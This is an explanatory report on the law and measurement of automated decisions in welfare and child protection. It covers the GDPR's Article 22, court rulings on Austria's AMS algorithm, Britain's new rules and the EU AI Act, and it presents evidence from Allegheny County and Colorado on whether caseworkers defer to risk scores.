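The country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned this judgment in *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023). The counsellors' final say did not settle the case, because the lenders in SCHUFA had the final say too. Training and instructions might show that counsellors did not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive in their choice of group. The lower court had not established which other factors mattered or how much, so it had to hold a hearing to find out.

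The judges also found that Austrian employment law was clear enough to let the AMS use people's data, including some health data, to estimate their job prospects, but that the employment service's statute did not authorise automated decisions under Article 22. Many welfare agencies are probably in a similar position, with a general mandate to check claims but no law that authorises automated decisions about them.

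On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, this time after looking at how counsellors were supposed to use the model. PPC Land reports its main reasons:

- Counsellors always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing their prospects.
- They could correct the score, and had to if their own assessment differed.
- Their training covered things the model left out, such as motivation, debts and housing problems.
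- They received an explanation of each classification and could ask a designated colleague to check its plausibility.
- The software could not overwrite their corrections.
- Offices monitored the corrections, so that managers could step in if a counsellor accepted every score.

This list is much more practical than the 2018 guidelines, and an agency could use it to check its own procedures. But none of these reasons shows how often counsellors changed a score. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt what an algorithm recommends. The judges answered that they saw "no indications" that counsellors would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions. Figures from the monitoring would have better answered the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's question about what role the score really played.

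The court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Although the AMS won, VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the agency had already had to delete all the data for the model and that the project is over.

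### Whether a flag is itself a decision

Under SCHUFA, a flag can count as a decision if staff draw strongly on it and the outcome significantly affects the person. Rotterdam's former model probably met the first condition, because a high enough score nearly always led to an invitation to a re-examination. The second is harder to judge, because the city and the independent commission disagreed about how burdensome the re-examination was. Copenhagen's investigators apparently pursue only a small share of flags, so a flag there has much less effect on whether someone is investigated.

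The CJEU declined to treat SCHUFA's score as merely preparatory. An agency could make a similar argument, that a flag only directs investigators to a case, much as a tip does, and that any decision comes later. The situations differ because the loan applicant was refused the loan, whereas many investigations end without consequences. Whether a flag significantly affects the claimant therefore depends on what it leads to. The effect is slight if someone only rereads a file, but might well be significant if the flag reliably leads to a home visit or months of inquiry.

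A Dutch judgment supports treating a flag as significant in itself. In 2020 the district court in The Hague struck down the law behind the SyRI fraud-flagging system. The court held that a risk report had no legal effect but did significantly affect the private life of the person it concerned. It left open whether the report was an automated decision under the GDPR, because it found the law violated the right to private life in any case.

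Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, explain why Article 22 is so hard to apply to processes with several stages. They identify five complications, all of which can arise in welfare:

- **Selective automation.** Caseworkers may examine most cases properly while software settles the rest. An average across the whole process can hide the people whom nobody looked at.
- **Locating the decision.** It could be the score, the cut-off, the invitation or the suspension.
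- **Possible and actual effects.** A flag that could have led to a suspension may end in nothing, and the law doesn't make clear which of the two counts.
- **Early stages that limit later ones.** A caseworker who carefully reviews a shortlist can't help anyone whom the software left off it.
- **Too much attention to the last step.** A good final review can distract from the sorting that came before it.

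Of these, selective automation is the most awkward for an agency that cites its caseworkers as evidence of human review. Suppose software ranks 1,000 requests for a hardship payment, rejects the lowest 400 and sends the other 600 to staff. No one reviewed the 400 requests the software rejected, even though the agency can truthfully say that people decide most requests and that software never grants one.

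Clicking to accept an algorithm's result is not enough to count as meaningful human review. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives an example from recruitment. A hiring manager considers the successful candidate's score and profile, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. Only the successful candidate has had meaningful human involvement. For a welfare agency, this means checking the quality of review separately for each group of cases, especially those that staff close fastest.

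*When is a Decision Automated?* argues that current legal definitions miss the many systems that assist officials without replacing them. It proposes classifying these systems by the fundamental rights at stake. That seems a better approach to algorithmic flags, since claimants lose some privacy when investigators search their homes, whether an official or an algorithm chose the address.

Agencies must follow the GDPR's general rules even when Article 22 does not apply. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of childcare benefit data. One violation was using applicants' nationality in a system that automatically marked some applications as risky. Officials reviewed those applications by hand, but the selection was still unlawful because using nationality in this way was discriminatory.

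### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules don't cover earlier decisions, so the old ones still govern the child benefit suspensions of 2025.

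A British agency can now let software make a significant decision without finding a law that specifically authorises it. The agency must tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, for which the agency normally needs either explicit consent or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest. Agencies that pay sickness or disability benefits almost always need such data, so the change makes less difference to them.

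Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision, so a claimant has grounds to ask how much the caseworker added to the score. Fraud investigators pursuing a crime may come under the separate law enforcement rules in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), which use the same definition but cover only decisions with adverse effects.

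The ICO published draft guidance for consultation on 31 March 2026 and plans to draw on it for a statutory code of practice (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage someone's rights. A fraud score that helps investigators choose whom to visit seems to fit this definition.

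However, the ICO adds that a decision needs some evaluation or analysis of personal information, not just the application of a rule a person has already set. A strict reading could exclude a system that stops every payment after 12 weeks' apparent absence, or every payment to an account above the savings limit. That would be a serious gap, because simple rules caused most of the worst failures described earlier. The ICO could close it by clarifying that a rule treating a flight booking as proof of residence does evaluate the person.

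One advantage of the British approach, which allows automation with safeguards, is that an agency can admit its decisions are automated and explain them to claimants. A ban gives the agency a strong reason to add an official who clicks "confirm" and then call the process human. The ICO accepts both consistent human involvement and openly automated decisions. But the safeguards largely depend on claimants using them, and a person whose payment has stopped may not know how. They also depend on agencies recognising when their human involvement is too weak, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the concept of human involvement inconsistently.

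### What other rules add

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that 20 restrict solely automated decisions. Green doubts, however, that people can provide the oversight such policies expect. Some newer European rules and some much older American ones apply even when an official makes the final decision.

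The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. If a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant adverse effects on someone, that person can ask the agency to explain the system's role in the decision.

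It is unclear whether a fraud flag falls into this category, because an agency may argue that choosing which files to check is not an evaluation of eligibility. The Act's exception for systems that only do preparatory work does not cover systems that profile people, as most risk models do. Fixed rules written entirely by people generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI, so the Act, like the ICO's draft, would not cover a system such as the child benefit match.

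The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027, and Compliance Kit describes the proposal as still under negotiation in 2026. An agency therefore needs to check the current text of the Act before relying on either date. For systems already in use before the duties start, public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

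The same package of proposals would amend the GDPR, according to the Austrian data protection authority's *Newsletter Nr. 3/2025* (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The Commission wants to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. This would change little for welfare agencies, because they would still need a law that allows such decisions and provides safeguards.

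Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases its requirements on a system's impact, which the department rates on a four-level scale. People must be involved during the process and a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels, while software may decide alone at the two lowest. The directive also covers systems that only support an official's decision, so a department can't avoid it by leaving the decision to a caseworker. But it doesn't bind the provinces, which run social assistance.

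American federal law instead focuses on verifying the facts. Rules that Congress passed in 1988 for computer matching with federal records generally bar an agency from suspending, reducing or ending a federal benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information. If the match concerns income, the agency must check whether the person actually had the money and when. It must then notify the person and give them time to contest the findings. Since 2015, the Department of Labor has told state unemployment agencies that they must also verify a match before acting on it.

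This is a useful addition to the European test. A Michigan investigator with full authority to change the result could still have relied on averaged wages, but one who had to establish in which weeks the claimant earned the money would probably have noticed the mistake.

### One flagged claim under both tests

Suppose a model flags Ana, who receives housing benefit, because of irregular deposits in her bank account and two recent changes of address. The deposits are repayments of a loan she made to her sister. The agency could respond in three ways:

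| After the flag | EU test | British test |
|---|---|---|
| Software suspends the payment and sends a letter | Prohibited unless a law with safeguards authorises it | Allowed with safeguards, but with stricter conditions for health data |
| An official sees the score and confirms nearly every suspension with a click | Probably the same, because the review is a token gesture | Probably the same, because the involvement is not meaningful |
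| A caseworker reads the file, asks Ana about the deposits and can drop the case | The suspension is not solely automated, but the flag could still count as a decision | Not solely automated if the caseworker's own assessment settles the case |

Under the EU test, the suspension is an automated decision with a legal effect, because no person took part in it and Ana loses money the law entitles her to. If no law authorises such suspensions, the agency has acted unlawfully even if Ana never complains. The official's click makes little difference, and under SCHUFA Ana could also object to the score itself, because the official follows it almost every time.

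If a caseworker asks about the deposits first, a bank statement and a message from the sister may end the matter, and Ana keeps her payment. She could still argue that the flag was a decision, but a request for one document probably doesn't affect her significantly. Her argument would be stronger if every flag led to a home visit.

In Britain, the agency could defend the automatic suspension by showing that it told Ana about the decision and offered her a human review. That review may come after her rent is due. A European law that authorised automatic suspensions could leave her in the same position, because the right to human intervention does not necessarily require a person to intervene before the payment stops.

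Now suppose the agency uses no model and suspends anyone who receives more than £1,000 in unexplained deposits within a month. Ana loses the same money for the same mistaken reason. The result under the EU test is the same, but under the ICO's draft the agency could argue that it only applied a rule and that its software made no decision.

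## How to measure whether caseworkers defer to scores

The Austrian court accepted that counsellors would not simply adopt jobseekers' scores, but it had no figures on how often they changed them. The share of flags that reviewers uphold is nearly useless on its own as a measure of deference, though an agency will probably start with it because its case system already records it.

Suppose two offices each uphold 95 percent of their flags. In the first, 95 of every 100 flags are right, and the reviewers clear the other five. In the second, only 30 of every 100 are right, as in the invented caseload, so reviewers who clear five flags catch at most five of the 70 false ones. The same uphold rate can therefore come from excellent reviewers or from reviewers who miss nearly every mistake.

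People can also agree with a score they have never seen. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge deciding on bail saw a risk tool's recommendation in randomly chosen cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases where the judge saw it and 69.9 percent where the judge did not. Most of the agreement therefore did not come from deference. Assuming that seeing the recommendation never led the judge to decide against it, it changed the decision in about 19 percent of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it.

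That last figure is the closest to what an agency needs, because a reviewer can defer to a score only when their own reading differs from it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance this way, as the probability that someone follows a recommendation given that it differs from their own.

### Three more useful rates

switch rate = first judgements changed to match the score / first judgements that differed from it

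catch rate = false flags cleared / all false flags

wrong-rejection rate = right flags cleared / all right flags

To calculate the switch rate, reviewers have to record a first judgement before they see the score. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed worked this way. They also point out that switching can't show whether the person was right to switch. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore distinguishes four outcomes:

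| First judgement | Advice | Person keeps first judgement | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

Over-reliance can occur without deference. A reviewer may reread the file because of a high score, misunderstand a bank statement and switch because of that mistake. Asking reviewers why they switched helps to distinguish deference from such mistakes, though they may not know why.

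The catch rate and the wrong-rejection rate only make sense together, since a reviewer who clears every flag catches every false one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test which counts only catches "rewards suspicion". It combines the two rates into a measure of how well someone tells right from wrong:

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(wrong-rejection rate)

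Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer who clears 30 percent of false flags and 30 percent of correct ones has a sensitivity of zero, meaning they distinguish between the two no better than chance. If the reviewer cleared 30 percent of false flags but only 5 percent of correct ones, sensitivity would be about 1.1.

A low catch rate doesn't prove deference either. Michigan's investigators, for example, might have averaged wages even if the computer had not. Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction between losses from following the advice too often or too rarely and losses from following it in the wrong cases.

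### Cases whose outcome nobody learns

An agency can calculate the catch rate only if it knows which flags were false. But when a reviewer clears a flag, the agency normally closes the file and never finds out whether the claim was wrong. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. An agency that looks only at the cases it investigated will find the false flags its reviewers upheld but miss all the correct flags they cleared.

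The agency can solve this by investigating a random sample of the flags that reviewers reject. Suppose reviewers reject 312 of the 695 flags in the invented caseload. The agency investigates 100 of those 312 at random and finds seven wrong claims, so it estimates that reviewers were wrong to reject about 22 flags and right to reject about 290. It investigates the 383 upheld flags anyway, and finds that 194 of those claimants were entitled to their benefit. Reviewers therefore rejected about 290 of the 484 mistaken flags, a catch rate of 60 percent, and about 22 of the 211 correct flags, a wrong-rejection rate of about 10 percent.

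Checking a random sample of unflagged cases lets the agency estimate how many errors the flags missed. If it checks 500 of the 9,305 unflagged claims and finds five wrong, about 93 of the 9,305 are probably wrong, though the 95 percent interval runs from about 40 to 216. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food benefits, illustrates the effect of leaving unflagged cases unreviewed. Even when the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, reviewing only its flags brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 27 when ordinary review continued alongside.

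Random checks burden people whom nobody suspects, so they should start with records the agency already holds. The staff who do the checks should not know which cases came from the random sample, a precaution Rotterdam took with its re-examinations.

Sometimes another source can supply the missing outcomes. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Differences between caseworkers can also help. Sweden's employment service assigns jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random, and some caseworkers leave many more people to search for work without a programme than others do. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, compares the share of people each caseworker leaves without a programme with the share of those people who find jobs. Extending the relationship between these two shares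 to a hypothetical caseworker who puts no one in a programme provides an estimate of how the whole group would have done without one. The estimate depends on the relationship holding beyond the observed data.

### Interviews, logs and cut-offs

Interviews and observation are weak evidence of how often caseworkers defer to scores. According to Raees and Papangelis, what people say about their trust in a system is a poor substitute for watching their decisions. Caseworkers may also read files more carefully while someone is sitting next to them. But interviews and observation are often the best way to find out why caseworkers defer. An observer may notice that the score fills the top of the screen, or that nobody on the team can open the payroll records.

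Override logs cover every case and cost little. ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to record when a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why. If one reviewer has cleared two of 900 flags and a colleague with similar files has cleared 120, a manager should find out why they differ. But the log can't show which of them is right, or why anyone agreed with a flag. Logging can also encourage agreement, because a form that asks for reasons only for overrides makes agreeing quicker. Swedish caseworkers, for example, had to give a reason only when they departed from one of the three main recommendations. An agency could avoid this problem by also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

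Comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off gives firmer evidence that a flag influences decisions. If an agency flags scores of 0.70 and above, cases at 0.69 and 0.71 are almost the same apart from the flag. If caseworkers investigate 30 percent of cases at 0.69 and 55 percent of cases at 0.71, the flag probably accounts for the difference. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased bail judges' lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases.

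This design can't show whether the influence was good. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that its result applies only to cases right at the threshold. A caseworker who follows the flag in borderline cases may still reject a score of 0.95 that is clearly wrong. The comparison also fails if something else changes at the cut-off. If dropping a flagged case needs a supervisor's signature, for example, the jump may reflect reluctance to ask for one.

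### Learning from accidental errors

System faults sometimes make it possible to test deference to scores in a way that nobody would dare to do deliberately. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault miscalculated some of the risk scores shown to child protection screeners. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores afterwards and compared reports that had shown the same score but should have had different ones. Screeners treated these reports differently, which they would not have done if they had followed the displayed scores blindly.

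This evidence is especially useful because trained staff were making real decisions and didn't know anyone was testing them. However, the corrected score is only a prediction, so a screener who departed from it may have been right. Most of the scoring errors were also small. The screeners had learned the job before the tool arrived and could still look up the original records, so the result may not hold for newer staff. An agency can prepare to study faults in its own tool by storing every score exactly as the caseworker saw it.

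### Fifty planted flags

An agency can also create errors deliberately. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. A benefit agency could run a simple version with 50 closed cases in which an investigation showed the claimant was entitled to the money. Staff outside the review team change the names and details, attach a flag to each case and leave the document that clears the claimant, such as a payslip, in the file. They add the cases to the normal queue over several weeks and make sure no letter or suspension can result.

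Suppose reviewers clear 15 of the 50. The catch rate is then 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 19 to 44 percent. That is probably above the roughly 18 percent at which review became better than immediate suspension in the invented caseload, but clearly below the 50 percent at which it became better than ignoring the flags.

If the agency sets 50 percent as its minimum, reviewers would have to clear 32 of the 50 before the whole interval lay above it. The number of planted flags needed depends on how far the true rate r is from the minimum m. For an 80 percent chance of a clear pass, it is approximately

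n = ((1.96 × √(m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(r(1 − r))) / (r − m))²

| True catch rate | Planted flags needed to show that it exceeds 50% |
|---:|---:|
| 55% | 782 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

Fifty flags are therefore enough to identify very good or very bad review, but too few to decide when the result is close. The formula also treats each flag as an independent trial. If a few reviewers handle all the flags, one careless reviewer can affect many results, so the agency needs more flags and preferably more reviewers.

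The agency should also plant some correct flags to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them. To measure deference, it also needs to know what reviewers would have decided without the flag. It could give the same team 50 similar files as routine reviews, with no flag or score. If reviewers clear 35 of those claims but only 15 of the 50 flagged ones, the flag has lowered the clearance rate by 40 percentage points, give or take 18. If they clear only 16 of the unflagged claims, the problem is more likely to be the training, records or time they have.

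Planted cases must look ordinary, because people who recognise a test may work differently. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that open tests in forensic laboratories do not resemble routine casework and may inflate accuracy. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore studied how evidence normally reached each section before creating test cases (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Airports have a similar problem when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage, because some of the pictures look unrealistic, which could make the test less useful (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

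How often planted cases appear can also affect the result. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when 2 percent of images contain one than when 50 percent do. If real false flags are rare, a queue full of planted ones would make reviewers look better than they are. The planted errors should also be as hard to spot as real ones. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people caught less than half as many false face matches at the strictest setting as at lower ones, because the remaining errors were harder to spot. An agency that improves its model should therefore repeat the test.

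A good caseworker might phone the claimant, which is hard to reproduce in a test with invented claimants. Unless a colleague plays the claimant, the test covers only what reviewers can learn from the file.

### Hiding the score at random

The strongest way to measure how a score affects decisions is to randomly assign access to it. The agency hides the score in some cases, or from some caseworkers, and compares the results. Because access is random, other differences between the groups should roughly even out. Natural experiments are less reliable. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a county where child protection teams could see scores only in morning sessions, but the morning teams also received somewhat different reports.

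A randomised trial measures an average effect, so good and bad changes can cancel out. In Dane County, the recommendations changed some of the judge's decisions without significantly improving their accuracy. A trial also can't identify which individual decisions involved deference, but planted cases can help.

Trials can give misleading results when caseworkers' judgment changes with experience. A caseworker who sees the score in half of their cases may start to judge the other half differently, so comparing the two halves may not show the score's true effect. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with such changes. Simulations in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) show that the measured effect can depend on how many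 of a judge's cases include the tool's advice.

Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of first seeing a score from the effect of getting used to it. Suppose caseworkers without scores catch 65 percent of false flags, those seeing a score for the first time catch 60 percent, and those who have used scores for six months catch 30 percent. First seeing a score lowers the catch rate by 5 points and getting used to scores lowers it by another 30, so a one-week trial would miss most of the harm. If the experienced group catches only 50 percent once the scores are removed, its members have also become 15 points worse at catching false flags on their own.

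To measure deference, Wang and Baiocchi propose that some caseworkers always see the score, some never see it, and others start or stop seeing it at different times. This design needs many caseworkers, so a small agency may learn more from planted flags.

### Overrides that only look wrong

All these designs need a standard for a correct decision, and accurately predicting the outcome may be the wrong one. Rambjer distinguishes predicting who will stay unemployed from predicting who will benefit from a job programme. Suppose Karin has a 20 percent chance of finding work alone and 22 percent with the programme, while Nils has 50 percent alone and 70 percent with it. If the only place were allocated by unemployment risk, Karin would get it, even if the risk scores were perfectly accurate. A caseworker who gave it to Nils would seem to have misjudged the risk, but would raise the chance of a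 job by 20 percentage points instead of two.

That does not automatically make Nils the right choice, since a government may also want to help those with the poorest prospects. In Rambjer's model, the value of a place is

value = α × risk of unemployment without the programme + (1 − α) × gain from the programme

where α is the weight on need. With these numbers, Nils should get the place if α is below 0.375 and Karin if it is above. Ranking people by risk is best at every cut-off only if the gain always rises with risk. Rambjer considers this reasonable for detention before trial, which prevents more crime the more likely a defendant is to commit one, but unlikely for job programmes.

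The same applies to choosing which flags to investigate. A 60 percent chance of a £50 overpayment is worth £30 on average, while a 30 percent chance of a £2,000 overpayment is worth £600. A caseworker who favours flags like the second will confirm fewer suspicions but recover more money. The planted flags avoid most of this difficulty because the caseworker has to judge a fact, whether the claimant was entitled to the benefit.

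An agency should decide what its score is meant to achieve before it counts overrides as mistakes. But Rambjer found that Swedish caseworkers' overrides did worse than the recommendations on both need and employment, so caseworkers can't defend every override by saying they were thinking of the benefit.

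## Whether child protection workers defer to risk scores

The best evidence on whether caseworkers defer to risk scores comes from American child protection hotlines. When someone reports that an adult may be abusing or neglecting a child, a screener reads the report, checks the family's records and decides whether to open an investigation. An investigator then visits the home and questions the parents and children. Screeners make this decision often, and the agency records both the score and the decision. According to Grimon and Mills, American agencies decide on about four million reports a year, and about 37 percent of children go through an investigation before adulthood.

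### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The first version contained two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it investigated. Both gave scores from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. A foster care score of 18 or more labeled the report "mandatory", though a supervisor could still decide against an investigation.

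Screeners took the tool into account. The county investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after the launch, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found that it chose different kinds of reports. Among reports whose correct score met the threshold for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Child protection workers did not always follow the label. They investigated 66 percent of cases when it was on the screen, and 57 percent of cases where the software fault had added it by mistake. The investigations in those mislabeled cases may not all reflect deference, since many of the families presumably scored just below the threshold.

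The fault more often made scores too low than too high, and screeners compensated well for the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to get a visit whatever score was displayed, even when their foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

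Screeners corrected much less for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared reports with the same displayed score, adjusting for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor. The chance of an investigation was 12 percentage points higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct, and less than 4 points lower when it was too high.

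The smaller number matters more to someone worried about false flags. Screeners were better at finding children whom the score had missed than at sparing families whom it had wrongly marked as dangerous. They may have been deliberately cautious, since ignoring a high score could leave a child in danger, while ignoring a low one only leads to a visit. The fault may also explain the difference, because it often replaced real entries in a family's history with zeros, and a screener who opened the records would have found the missing history.

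### Newer screeners

Cheng and Chouldechova examined whether newer staff rely more on the score by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had worked with and without the tool, to 16 who joined later and 49 temporary or occasional staff.

The newer screeners followed the score more closely than the senior ones. For otherwise similar reports, each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points with a senior screener and 1.1 with a newer one. Going from a score of 1 to a score of 20 therefore raised the chance by about 15 percentage points with a senior screener and 21 with a newer one. Similar reports rarely have scores that far apart, so the practical effect is small. Temporary staff followed the score no more closely than senior screeners did, which suggests that inexperience isn't the whole explanation. They may have used the tool too rarely to come to rely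 on it.

The newer staff were just as good as senior staff at noticing scores that were too low. On reports without the mandatory label, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by 14 percentage points among senior screeners, 15 among newer screeners and 14 among temporary staff. But the newer screeners worked alongside people who remembered the job without scores, and an office with no such people could behave differently.

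The link between scores and decisions also strengthened after February 2019, when, according to Cheng and Chouldechova, the county fixed the fault. For reports about Black and white children, each extra point on the score was associated with a chance of investigation that was 0.6 percentage points higher while the fault lasted and 1.9 percentage points higher afterwards. The link would have strengthened somewhat even if screeners had never looked at the score, because a correct score reflects the same records they read. But screeners may also have become more used to following the score, and the county had introduced a new version of the tool by then.

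### Racial gaps with and without workers' judgement

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022; the first author is a different Cheng) compares workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule based on the score alone, under which the county would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
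|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workers before the tool, 2015–2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| The score alone, 2016–2018 | 71% | 51% | 20 |

These rates aren't directly comparable with De-Arteaga and colleagues' 45 percent, because the two teams prepared the data differently.

Workers departed from the imaginary rule for about 36 percent of the children, adding some Black and white families that the rule would have left out and dropping others that it would have included. When Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors in 2021, several said that the tool gave families with a long history of contact with public services scores that were too high. Because Black families in the county have more such contact on average, correcting for those high scores narrows the racial gap even if nobody intends to.

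One caseworker, for example, expected a very high score for a family that had used public mental health services more than 50 times, but the score was 20. The caseworker still wanted to close the report, because the child was already in custody and a home visit would have achieved nothing.

The smaller gap came with lower accuracy on one measure. Judging by later reports and foster care placements, the score-only rule would have been correct for 51 percent of children, while workers were correct for 46.5 percent. But the designers had trained the tool to predict outcomes like these, whereas the workers were looking for immediate dangers such as an empty fridge or a drunk driver. Foster care is also an awkward standard, because a child can enter it only if the county intervenes. The figures therefore don't show which approach protected children better, or how much of the gap reflected real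 differences in need.

It is unclear whether the tool caused the fall from 11.3 to 9 points, because the county introduced it everywhere at once and other policies changed around the same time. Cheng and Chouldechova found no remaining link between race and screening decisions after adjusting for the fault and the details of each report. That adjustment can hide unfairness, though, if neighbours and teachers report Black families for things they would overlook in white ones.

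### What became of the tool

Allegheny replaced the first version in November 2018. According to Cheng and colleagues, the second version no longer predicts new reports or uses public assistance records, but it uses birth records. It also labels some reports low-risk, and these are closed by default unless a supervisor overrides that. In one case the researchers observed, a mother was accused of withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, and a caseworker decided to challenge the low-risk label because someone had made a similar report before.

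The county was still using the second version in 2022, but most of the evidence above concerns the first, so it doesn't show how often staff challenge the low-risk label. If they accept a mistaken default against investigation, a child could be left without help.

### The Colorado trial

Allegheny's history can show that workers resist some scores, but not whether children are better off when workers see the scores. Grimon and Mills tested this in a trial of 4,681 children in 2,832 reports in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. They randomly assigned families to have their scores shown to staff or hidden, and a family normally stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

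Teams of about six people met each weekday morning. One member read out the new report, others looked up records, and the team discussed the family until everyone agreed. For families in the tool group, someone could also open a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score used several hundred facts, mostly about the household's past contact with child protection, to predict the child's chance of being placed in foster care within two years. It did not use race or the current allegation. Managers encouraged teams to consult the score but didn't check whether they did. According to their notes, teams consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

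The researchers followed hospital records for the 3,431 children reported in the first year. Children in the comparison group had an average of 0.21 injury-related hospital visits, and those in the tool group had 0.06 fewer, a reduction of 29 percent. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 6 to 51 percent. The share of children in the worst 1 percent on a combined measure of harm fell from 1.6 to 0.5 percent, a difference of about 20 children.

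Hospital visits for cancer and Covid did not fall, and total visits did not fall significantly. This makes it less likely that the drop in other visits came from frightened parents avoiding doctors. Grimon and Mills limited the hospital analysis to the first year without having planned to in advance, but they got similar results when they included everyone.

The teams achieved this while investigating about 30 percent of reported children, roughly the same share as without the tool. They did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores. If they had deferred to the scores, investigations would probably have shifted towards those children.

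The racial results are less certain. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similarly low scores. With the tool, the rates were about the same. A low score may have given teams the confidence to leave a family alone. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had only a few dozen children. The gap is so large that another county should repeat the test before anyone relies on its size. The sample is also too small to rule out more harm among the low-scoring Black children whom teams no longer investigated.

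### Would the score have done better alone?

Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They could not let the software decide for a third group because the law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score.

They started with the comparison group, where workers had decided without the tool. If the workers and the imaginary rule agreed, the child's actual hospital record showed the outcome. If workers had investigated a child whom the rule would have left alone, the researchers assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm, which favours the rule. The hardest cases were children whom only the rule would have investigated. For them, the researchers subtracted an assumed benefit from the harm that actually occurred:

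estimated harm = the larger of (observed harm − assumed benefit of an investigation) and the lowest possible harm

Nobody knows the true benefit, so the analysis used values from zero to four standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much a quantity varies between people). Children who went into foster care differed from the others by less than half a standard deviation. For any assumed benefit below one standard deviation, children did slightly better when workers used the tool than under the score alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. For larger benefits, the two approaches did about equally well.

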